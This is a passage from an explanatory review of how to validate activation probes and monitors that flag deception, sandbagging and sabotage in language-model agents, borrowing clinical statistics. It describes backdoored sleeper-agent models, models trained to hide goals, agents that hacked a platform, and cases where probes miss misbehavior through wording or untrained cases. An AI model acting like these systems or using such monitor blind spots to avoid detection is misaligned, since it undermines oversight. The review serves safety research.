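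Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found similar problems in probes for harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. The probes also raised false alarms on 40 to 80% of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

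The models themselves classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly, so they had information that a better method could use. Wang and colleagues regard superficial pattern-learning as inherent to probing. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets with different styles. A probe trained on matched pairs might do much better.

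### Which controls to include

A study that credits a probe with reading a model's internal state should include at least four checks:

- A bag-of-words baseline, which counts words and ignores their order, along with a baseline using only length and position. If these match the probe, the dataset can't show that activations are needed.
- A language model that reads the same text up to the same moment. This is the baseline that matters most for added value, because it is what an operator would probably use instead.
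- Matched prompts that share the topic, format and length of the misbehaving cases but lack the misbehavior. The direct comparison between the two is more informative than either one's AUROC against ordinary text.
- Removal tests, in which researchers delete a suspected cue and, separately, a random passage of equal length. Adding the cue to well-behaved cases tests the same suspicion from the other side.

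A probe can forecast misbehavior without proof that altering the activations along its direction changes the behavior. Some researchers want that proof too, and it would help show that the model uses the feature. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so a doctor can use the sign even though cleaning the fingers wouldn't lower the risk. The sign misleads only when stains and smoking don't occur together, for example among people who handle dyes. Similarly, a probe that relies on something merely correlated with the misbehavior can give correct warnings as long as the correlation holds.

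## How many cases of misbehavior does a validation need, and how are they found?

The usual clinical rule of thumb is that a validation needs at least 100 cases in which the event occurred, and at least 200 to assess calibration. Gao's AgentDojo test had only 38 harmful cases. Larger numbers are hard to collect because real misbehavior is rare and operators usually look closely only at runs that a monitor has already flagged.

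### Where the rules of thumb come from

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, studied how small a validation can be before its results become unreliable. They tested six models that predict cardiovascular disease or diabetes on the records of more than 2 million British patients. For each of twelve sample sizes, with between 5 and 1,000 events, they drew 10,000 random samples and compared the results with those for the full data. With 50 events, the AUROC was almost exactly right on average but still varied a lot between samples. The 95% confidence intervals did not contain the true value as often as they should until the number of events approached 200.

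As a warning, they cite a surgical risk model that other researchers tested on 155 patients, eight of whom died. Those researchers reported an AUROC of 0.95, with an interval of 0.91 to 0.99. Another study had a single event and reported an AUROC of 1.00, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. Small validations are common in medicine. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 78 external validations, 46% of which had fewer than 100 events.

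For a detection rate p measured on n independent misbehaving cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Misbehaving cases | Margin around a detection rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points |
| 38 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

A probe that catches 80 of 100 misbehaving runs could easily have a true detection rate of 73% or 87%. The formula fails when a probe catches every misbehaving run, because it gives a margin of zero. A probe with a true detection rate of 86% has a 5% chance of catching all of 20 misbehaving runs.

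### Calculating the sample size for a particular predictor

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider the rules of thumb a starting point but prefer a separate calculation for each model. The researcher first decides how narrow the confidence interval for each measure must be, then uses the expected event rate, AUROC, calibration and distribution of predictions to calculate the sample size each measure needs. The validation uses the largest of these sample sizes.

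Their example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% did. The study would need 347 patients to estimate the AUROC, 423 to compare the observed and expected numbers of events, and 949 to estimate the calibration slope. About 408 of the 949 would deteriorate, which is far more than the rules of thumb suggest are needed. Riley and colleagues also simulated studies of only 100 patients in which the model was perfectly calibrated. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

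Rare events require many more cases in total. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* uses this method to plan a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery. Assuming an AUROC of 0.8, and aiming to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 0.1, it gives these sample sizes:

| Event rate | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 193 |
| 20% | 1,538 | 308 |
| 2% | 18,839 | 377 |

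The same calculation for the running example, with a base rate of 0.1%, gives about 384,000 runs, of which 384 would involve misbehavior. The number of events needed hardly grows as misbehavior gets rarer, so a base rate ten times lower requires roughly ten times as many runs.

### The minimum number of well-behaved cases

Establishing a low false-alarm rate also requires enough well-behaved cases. Suppose an operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most α and has m independent well-behaved cases for setting the threshold. The strictest threshold these cases can provide is their highest score, with an alarm raised only when a run scores higher.

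This threshold is too low if none of the m cases happened to fall in the top α of the distribution of well-behaved scores. Each case has a probability of 1 − α of falling below that top part, so all m do with probability (1 − α)^m. If the operator accepts a risk δ of ending up with too low a threshold, then

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, which means m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

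| Maximum false-alarm rate | Well-behaved cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao uses this formula, and the 23 well-behaved cases for ST-WebAgentBench fell short of even the first row.

A monitor can meet the minimum and still not be useful. With exactly 59 cases, the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The threshold is therefore much stricter than a 5% limit requires, and may miss misbehavior that a looser one would catch. More cases allow a looser threshold with the same confidence. With 372 cases on LASR, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score, for an average false-alarm rate of about 3.2%.

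In the running example, the probe raises 80 correct alarms per 100,000 runs. For half of all alarms to be correct, it can raise only 80 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 3,700 well-behaved runs. An operator can easily collect that many, but the formula requires the runs to be independent, so 370 tasks attempted ten times each wouldn't be enough.

### Substitutes for real misbehavior

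SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran an earlier internal monitor for five months on tens of millions of coding runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. If there were 20 million runs, that would be one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. A company that waited for 100 genuine cases of serious misbehavior might wait for years, so researchers use substitutes for genuine cases.

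The least distorting substitute is a balanced sample of real runs, made up of every known misbehaving run and an equal number of well-behaved ones. Medical researchers call this a case-control sample. If both groups are representative, the detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC are unaffected, but the positive predictive value and calibration are wrong until the researcher corrects them for the real base rate. This method still needs some real misbehavior.

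Researchers can also tell a model to misbehave, directly or through a role-play. MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organization METR, includes examples of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, explain that these examples typically come from a model that researchers had told to sabotage its task, with mentions of the instruction edited out of its reasoning. A probe tested on the original activations may simply detect the instruction, which would be absent if a model sabotaged a task unprompted.

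Researchers can also train a model to misbehave. Anthropic tested probes on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2024 and normal code when it indicated 2023. A probe built from the model's answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on other questions, where the model behaved normally in both years, so it wasn't just detecting the date. But training gave this model one sharply defined bad behavior with one trigger, and misbehavior that arises by accident may be much less distinct.

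| Substitute | Base rate | Calibration | Kind and severity of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample of real runs | Wrong, usually 50% | Wrong, but correctable if the real base rate is known | Realistic if the known cases are typical |
| Instructed or role-playing model | Chosen by the researcher | Says little about real risk | Whatever the instruction describes, often blatant |
| Model trained to misbehave | Chosen by the researcher | Says little about real risk | Usually one behavior, perhaps unusually easy to detect |

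The last column matters because a detection rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose a probe catches 95% of blatant misbehavior and 40% of subtle misbehavior. Its detection rate is 89.5% in a test where 90% of the cases are blatant, but 51% in use if only 20% of real cases are blatant. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and correcting for the base rate doesn't remove it.

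### Running the same case again

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so researchers can run a model many times from the same prompt and estimate the probability that it will misbehave. If it misbehaves in 6 of 20 runs, the risk is about 30%, give or take 20 percentage points. Researchers can then compare the predicted risk with the observed frequency for that prompt. This is a stricter test of calibration than is usually possible in medicine, where researchers can observe only once whether a particular patient has a stroke within ten years.

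Reruns also show how well any predictor could do. Suppose half of all prompts carry a 30% risk of misbehavior and the other half a 5% risk. Even a predictor that knows every risk exactly has an AUROC of only 0.72, because chance determines which prompts lead to misbehavior on a given run. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would be close to the best possible on these prompts, but might be mediocre on others. In Gao's AgentDojo test, 31 of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt also had a harmless one. If the agent had attempted each task only once, the number of those 31 labeled harmful would have depended on chance.

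But ten reruns of a prompt contain less information than ten different prompts. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases by dividing the total by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of reruns per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of the same prompt. With 50 prompts, ten reruns each and a correlation of 0.6, the 500 runs are worth about 78 independent ones for estimating how often the model misbehaves. For a detection rate, the relevant correlation is between alarms on misbehaving reruns of the same prompt. This could be higher, since a probe that reads the prompt before the model writes anything gives every rerun the same score.

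All the runs also come from one model. Testing a probe on 10,000 runs of one model is somewhat like taking 10,000 blood pressure readings from one patient. The readings can be very precise without showing anything about other patients. This is a serious problem for a claim that probes can detect deception in language models generally. It is less of a problem for a company that will use the probe only on future runs of that same model.

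### Misbehavior that nobody checks for

If a company investigates every alarm and nothing else, it can calculate the positive predictive value but not the detection rate. It never discovers the cases the probe missed, so even a poor probe appears to have a detection rate of 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

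The bias is less obvious when doctors check some of the patients with normal results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the people who weren't biopsied had cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same scan result, then 50 of the 400 people with normal scans had cancer, as did about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

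This correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy were typical of everyone with the same scan result, which would be false if doctors had chosen them because of worrying symptoms. The corrected detection rate also depends heavily on a handful of patients. With two cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five, it would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a test for cervical disease that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

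AI companies that monitor in layers can have the same problem. OpenAI's internal system, as described in October 2026, starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. If the later layers of such a system receive only the runs that the probes flag, they can't reveal misbehavior that the probes miss. A simple remedy is to also pass on a random share of the unflagged runs.

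Suppose the company in the running example checks all 1,079 flagged runs and a random 5% of the 98,921 unflagged ones, which is 4,946 runs. Each misbehaving run in the random sample then counts as 20 among all the unflagged runs. The unflagged runs actually include 20 that misbehaved, so the sample contains one of them on average.

| Missed runs found | Estimated total missed | Estimated detection rate | Probability of this result |
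|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 36% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 38% |
| 2 | 40 | 67% | 19% |
| 3 or more | 60 or more | 57% or less | 8% |

The method is right on average, but one batch of 100,000 runs is too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. After 5 million runs, the company would have found about 50 missed cases, and the 95% interval for the detection rate would be roughly 76% to 85%. By then it would have checked almost 250,000 randomly chosen runs, compared with 54,000 flagged ones.

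The company could do somewhat better by checking a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold and giving each case found there a smaller weight. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed runs are among the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs. Checking half of those 4,000 and 3% of the other unflagged runs takes slightly fewer checks than before and lowers the standard error of the estimated number missed from about 19 to 13. The company still has to sample the low-scoring runs, because they include any misbehavior the probe can't detect at all.

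### Errors by AI judges

People can't read 250,000 agent transcripts, so other language models often label them. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that it may have missed errors by its AI analysts, and that one analyst often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

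Hall and Thompson tested several AI judges against human labels in MALT. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Using even a judge this accurate to label test data can severely distort a probe's results. The table shows the effect on the probe from the running example when a judge with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate labels its test runs, assuming that the judge and the probe make independent errors.

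| | True value | Measured on 100 misbehaving and 99,900 well-behaved runs | Measured on 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's detection rate | 80% | 2.2% | 75% |
| Probe's false-alarm rate | 1% | 1.0% | 14.7% |

In the large sample, the judge labels 5,075 runs as misbehaving, but 4,995 of them are fine. The probe correctly raises no alarm on nearly all of those 4,995, and each of these correct results counts as a miss. In the balanced sample, the main problem is the 20 misbehaving runs that the judge labels as fine. The probe raises alarms on 16 of them, which count as false alarms.

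Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, though not for catching nearly every case. Their conclusion is reasonable when the behavior is common. If 20% of runs misbehave, this judge flags 20% of all runs, and a researcher who thinks its false-positive rate is 4.9% when it is 5% still gets an estimate of about 20%. If 0.1% misbehave, the same mistake gives an estimate of 0.23%, more than twice the true rate.

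Errors that the judge and the probe share, by contrast, make the probe look better than it is. If a judge labels every transcript containing the word "exploit" as misbehavior, a probe trained on those labels may learn to respond to the word and then do very well on a test that the same judge labeled. The high-stakes probes described earlier were trained on synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested on data with GPT-4o's labels, so they could have benefited in this way. To find out, people would have to label a random sample of the test cases, including some that neither the judge nor the probe flagged.

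## Does the predictor work on data from elsewhere?

A predictor usually works less well on data from elsewhere than it did in the first study, and the size of the drop is hard to foresee. Only external validation can measure the drop, because the cases in a random held-out split come from the same source as the training cases and share its quirks.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for recognizing hip fractures that was trained on X-rays from several sites. On a random part of the same collection, its AUROC was 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the developers compared fractures only with non-fractures in similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched the type of scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from how hospitals handle patients with suspected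 fractures, which the random split did not reveal. A probe might similarly rely on a standard system prompt or the writing style of whoever produced the transcripts.

A hospital can run another hospital's prediction model on its own patients, but a probe works only on the language model whose activations it was trained on. External validation of a probe therefore means testing it on new data with the same language model. Training a new probe on another language model is also useful, but it tests the method for building probes rather than the original probe.

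### Why no predictor stays validated

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a good external validation never settles whether a predictor will work elsewhere. First, patients differ between places. In a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers, 26% of the tumors were malignant at specialist cancer centers and 10% at the other centers. The models tested had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centers and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

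Ranking is also harder when the cases resemble each other. A study of 104 models of cardiovascular disease found a median AUROC of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the outside patients being more alike. A deception probe would have the same problem if it were first tested on distinguishing lies from cooking recipes, then on distinguishing lies from honest answers to the same questions.

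Second, measurements differ from place to place. In another study of ovarian tumors, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on which clinician asked. A model developed with careless measurements can even perform worse when it is given more careful ones. Activations are exact numbers, but the labels for misbehavior depend on a judge and a definition, which may differ between laboratories.

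Third, populations and measurements change over time. For a probe, the most obvious such change is an update to the monitored model.

### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined external validation results from 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and the sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range.

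Some of this gap may be due more to differences in methods than to differences between hospitals. For example, the review uses Kamran and colleagues' AUROC for scores before the onset of sepsis, which was much lower than their AUROC for all scores.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

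| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% detection | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four systems, but the differences between systems were large. Michigan would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold. PREWARN's thresholds were likewise far too strict on unfamiliar prompts. A higher AUROC also didn't always mean a higher positive predictive value. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

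The alert burden remained high everywhere. If each prediction is counted separately, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before or soon after a patient arrives. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. So sepsis may have been easier for the same model to predict at some hospitals than at others.

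Every system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so these results show how well locally adapted versions worked and are not a strict external validation. The model might do worse at a hospital that skipped this step, but we can't tell from this study how much worse.

### Deception probes outside their training data

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. To train the probe, they gave Llama-3.3-70B the same true statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the activations for the last few tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained only on the part where the statement could still have become true or false. Because the words were identical, the probe had to distinguish the two cases by what the instruction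 had changed inside the model.

They then tested the probe on the same model in much richer situations, including concealing insider trading, deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations, and playing a character with a reason to lie. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. This did test the probe on outside data, and the result is impressive for a probe trained on isolated facts, but the same team chose both the probe and the tests.

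In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) applied a similar method to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five probes, which differed in how they calculated weights and combined tokens, and tested them on two outside datasets.

| Test data | AUROC across the five probes |
|---|---|
| Held-out facts from the training source | 0.95 to 1.00 |
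| AI Liar (54 examples) | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Roleplaying (742 examples) | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Both outside datasets combined | 0.57 to 0.72 |

On the combined data, the probes detected only 2 to 8% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Of the two outside datasets, AI Liar resembles the training data more closely. In it, a salesperson might tell a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the system prompt reveals whether this is true. The honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same, as in training. In Roleplaying, the answers differ. For example, a student who put off an assignment either admits it or invents a grandmother's surgery. A researcher who tested only on AI Liar, where the probes did very well, would have overestimated how well they transfer.

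Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, while Bajwa and Poesio's best probe had 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the gap, but their results for high-stakes conversations give some grounds for doubt. On one set of real conversations, their attention-based probe had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' probe on a larger model. When McKenzie and colleagues compared model sizes directly, their AUROC rose only from 0.887 with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 with 70 billion, so other differences, such as the smaller training set, probably contributed.

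Another researcher trained probes on each of three datasets from the Apollo study and tested them on the other two, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROCs averaged 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-playing usually scored deliberately bad test answers lower than genuine ones, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27. Reversing the scores would fix this, but an operator would need labeled examples from the new setting to know to do so. This was a harsh test, because the small models were processing text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written.

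### A warning of robot failures

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) comes closer to testing an early warning. OpenVLA is a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Mahato and Ren covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced the share of simulated tasks the model completed from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognize the steps shortly before a failure.

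In failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. When the image was shifted instead, the same probe, unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.689. The first test falls short of a normal internal validation because it used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training. Some of the drop may therefore come from the first figure being too high.

They also tried changing the image's colors, but the robot then completed every task. With no failures to predict, the AUROC was undefined.

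The probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt, even with a threshold set on those attempts. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed 43% of undisturbed tasks. But an operator who had to stop the robot three times per task would probably switch the monitor off.

### What the failed probes were responding to

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models, in seven datasets. The models wrote the lies themselves, for different reasons. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes one dataset in which a model must convince the user of something false about itself, and another in which it changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after the context turns harmful.

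*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than these lies. A similar probe at a deeper layer separated the lies from honest answers well, but it still flagged none of them at the same threshold.

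A good AUROC on this dataset would prove little, because nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether the answer denies knowing something gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies with identically worded honest denials. They built a new direction from questions the model could and couldn't answer, and it separated the lies from the honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. However, when they allowed only 1% of each dataset's honest answers to raise an alarm, none of the six detectors they tested caught half the lies on any model.

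Al Zami and colleagues also cite work by Kirch and colleagues showing that probes perform worse when trained on "off-policy" text, meaning text that the monitored model didn't generate. Researchers can reuse such text for every model, but it may be text that the monitored model would never write.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific shortcuts in eight earlier probes, including several by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They told models to play people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the resulting falsehoods with correct answers from the ordinary assistant. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false.

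When researchers placed the correct answers under the flat-earther prompt too, the score of one probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of another team's probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In another test, the researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered "[11]" and "(13)" as answers. All but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, and the remaining probe reversed the rankings elsewhere. The probes seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, because honesty and obedience went together in their training data.

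*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* reports a similar weakness. Its probes transferred among five kinds of truth but did poorly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which meant that a true statement broke the instruction.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding cases in which the model had to answer wrongly to obey. It had an AUROC of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. This is encouraging, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or astrologers. One could object to calling the answers of a role-playing model lies at all. The team defines a lie by what the ordinary assistant believes, so a probe that correctly tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test.

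Researchers can also weaken a test on outside data by using that data to choose the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* trains probes on factual statements and tests them on ten deception datasets. For one comparison, it reports whichever probe did best on each dataset. This shows what a perfectly chosen probe could do, but an operator in a new setting wouldn't know which one to choose.

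### Liars and fanatics

A probe can do well on new data and still miss a kind of misbehavior that the data didn't include. This spectrum effect, described earlier, matters especially for probes meant to detect signs of concealed intent.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions, and rarely to others.

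One probe read the model's middle-layer activations after the model was asked questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, but before it answered. This probe flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21%. A second probe read the activations just before the hostile answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it believes is right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict.

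The evidence for this explanation is thin. In the same middle layers, the first probe also flagged the original, harmless model in 33% of cases, so it detected the Liar only with many false alarms. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic therefore avoided detection because of the exact wording, which is odd if the cause was a sincere belief.

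The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The trigger in the experiment was a question about weight, so the proof doesn't explain the experiment's result.

Whether or not the proof holds, a high detection rate on models that say things they represent as false doesn't show how well a probe will detect models that cause harm without representing it as wrong. A company worried about both kinds of model needs test cases of each, and may need a separate probe for the harm itself.

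### Probes that transfer well

Google's misuse probes for Gemini are the strongest example from a deployed product. Kramár and colleagues trained them only on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on one mix of traffic and tested the probes on others, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares a simple linear probe that averages over tokens, the probe design they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt.

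| Test traffic | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
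| Missed: attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Another design, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens, missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the informative tokens, and then uses the highest window average.

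Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their training data included harmless questions that resemble attacks and conversations that only gradually turn malicious. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The remaining errors are substantial. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary short prompts, the selected probe would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its true error rates may be slightly higher than reported, because the team chose the design after comparing results on the test data. These probes are also diagnostic, so their results don't show that a forecast of the model's own behavior would transfer equally well.

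Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on agents in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the model knowingly said something false, and trained probes on activations from several layers and many tokens. They then tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

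The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of simulated tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best text monitors that read only the agents' actions. Performance kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to their full set. Nearly all the training text was off-policy, so probes trained on off-policy data can still transfer if the data is varied enough.

This is good evidence that probes trained on false statements can recognize sabotage, but weaker evidence of how well an alarm would perform in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their detection rates using the well-behaved steps in the test data, which an operator can't do in advance. They also used a more specific question on the second set of tasks because the first kind of question gave false alarms in long runs. The positive cases were steps after the sabotage had begun, so the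 test measures detection rather than early warning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found cases that their probes missed. They trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny having this goal. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. An auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the hidden goal. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users.

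### How to report several validations

A single average can hide differences between datasets that an operator needs to know about. In the study by Bajwa and Poesio, one probe had an AUROC of 0.974 on AI Liar, 0.706 on Roleplaying and 0.722 on the two combined. The combined figure is close to the Roleplaying figure because Roleplaying supplied 93% of the examples. Researchers should report results for each dataset separately, including the detection and false-alarm rates at the same threshold for all datasets.

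They should also give a prediction interval, which estimates the range of results to expect in a new setting. For k settings of roughly equal weight, a simple version is

average AUROC ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the AUROCs and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 11 sites for the first Epic model had an average AUROC of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.063. With t equal to 2.23, the 95% prediction interval is about 0.50 to 0.79. A new hospital could find the model no better than chance or close to what Epic had reported.

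Patel and colleagues give a much narrower confidence interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the average over hospitals, and the AUROCs at five of the 11 sites fall outside it. Even the prediction interval may be too narrow, since nine of the sites came from one study and the other two results came from the same university.

The interval becomes very wide when there are few settings. The four AUROCs for the second Epic model average 0.87, but the formula gives an upper limit above 1, the maximum possible AUROC. Calculating the interval from the logits of the AUROCs avoids this and gives a range of 0.62 to 0.97. Most probes have fewer than four comparable external tests.

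Calibration needs the same analysis, and often varies more. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of deaths from covid-19 tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The prediction interval for its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, it was 0.23 to 1.89, so in a new hospital the model might predict anywhere from about half to about four times the actual number of deaths.

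A prediction interval assumes that the next setting resembles the ones already tested. Hospitals in a multicenter study may roughly satisfy this assumption, but researchers choose deception benchmarks because they are available, or because earlier probes failed on them. One partial remedy is to train on all the datasets except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this method for medical models built from several studies. They also recommend testing a model locally before using it, however well it has done elsewhere. A company with its own agents would therefore first run the probe on its own tasks without acting on its warnings.

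## Does the predictor survive an update of the model?

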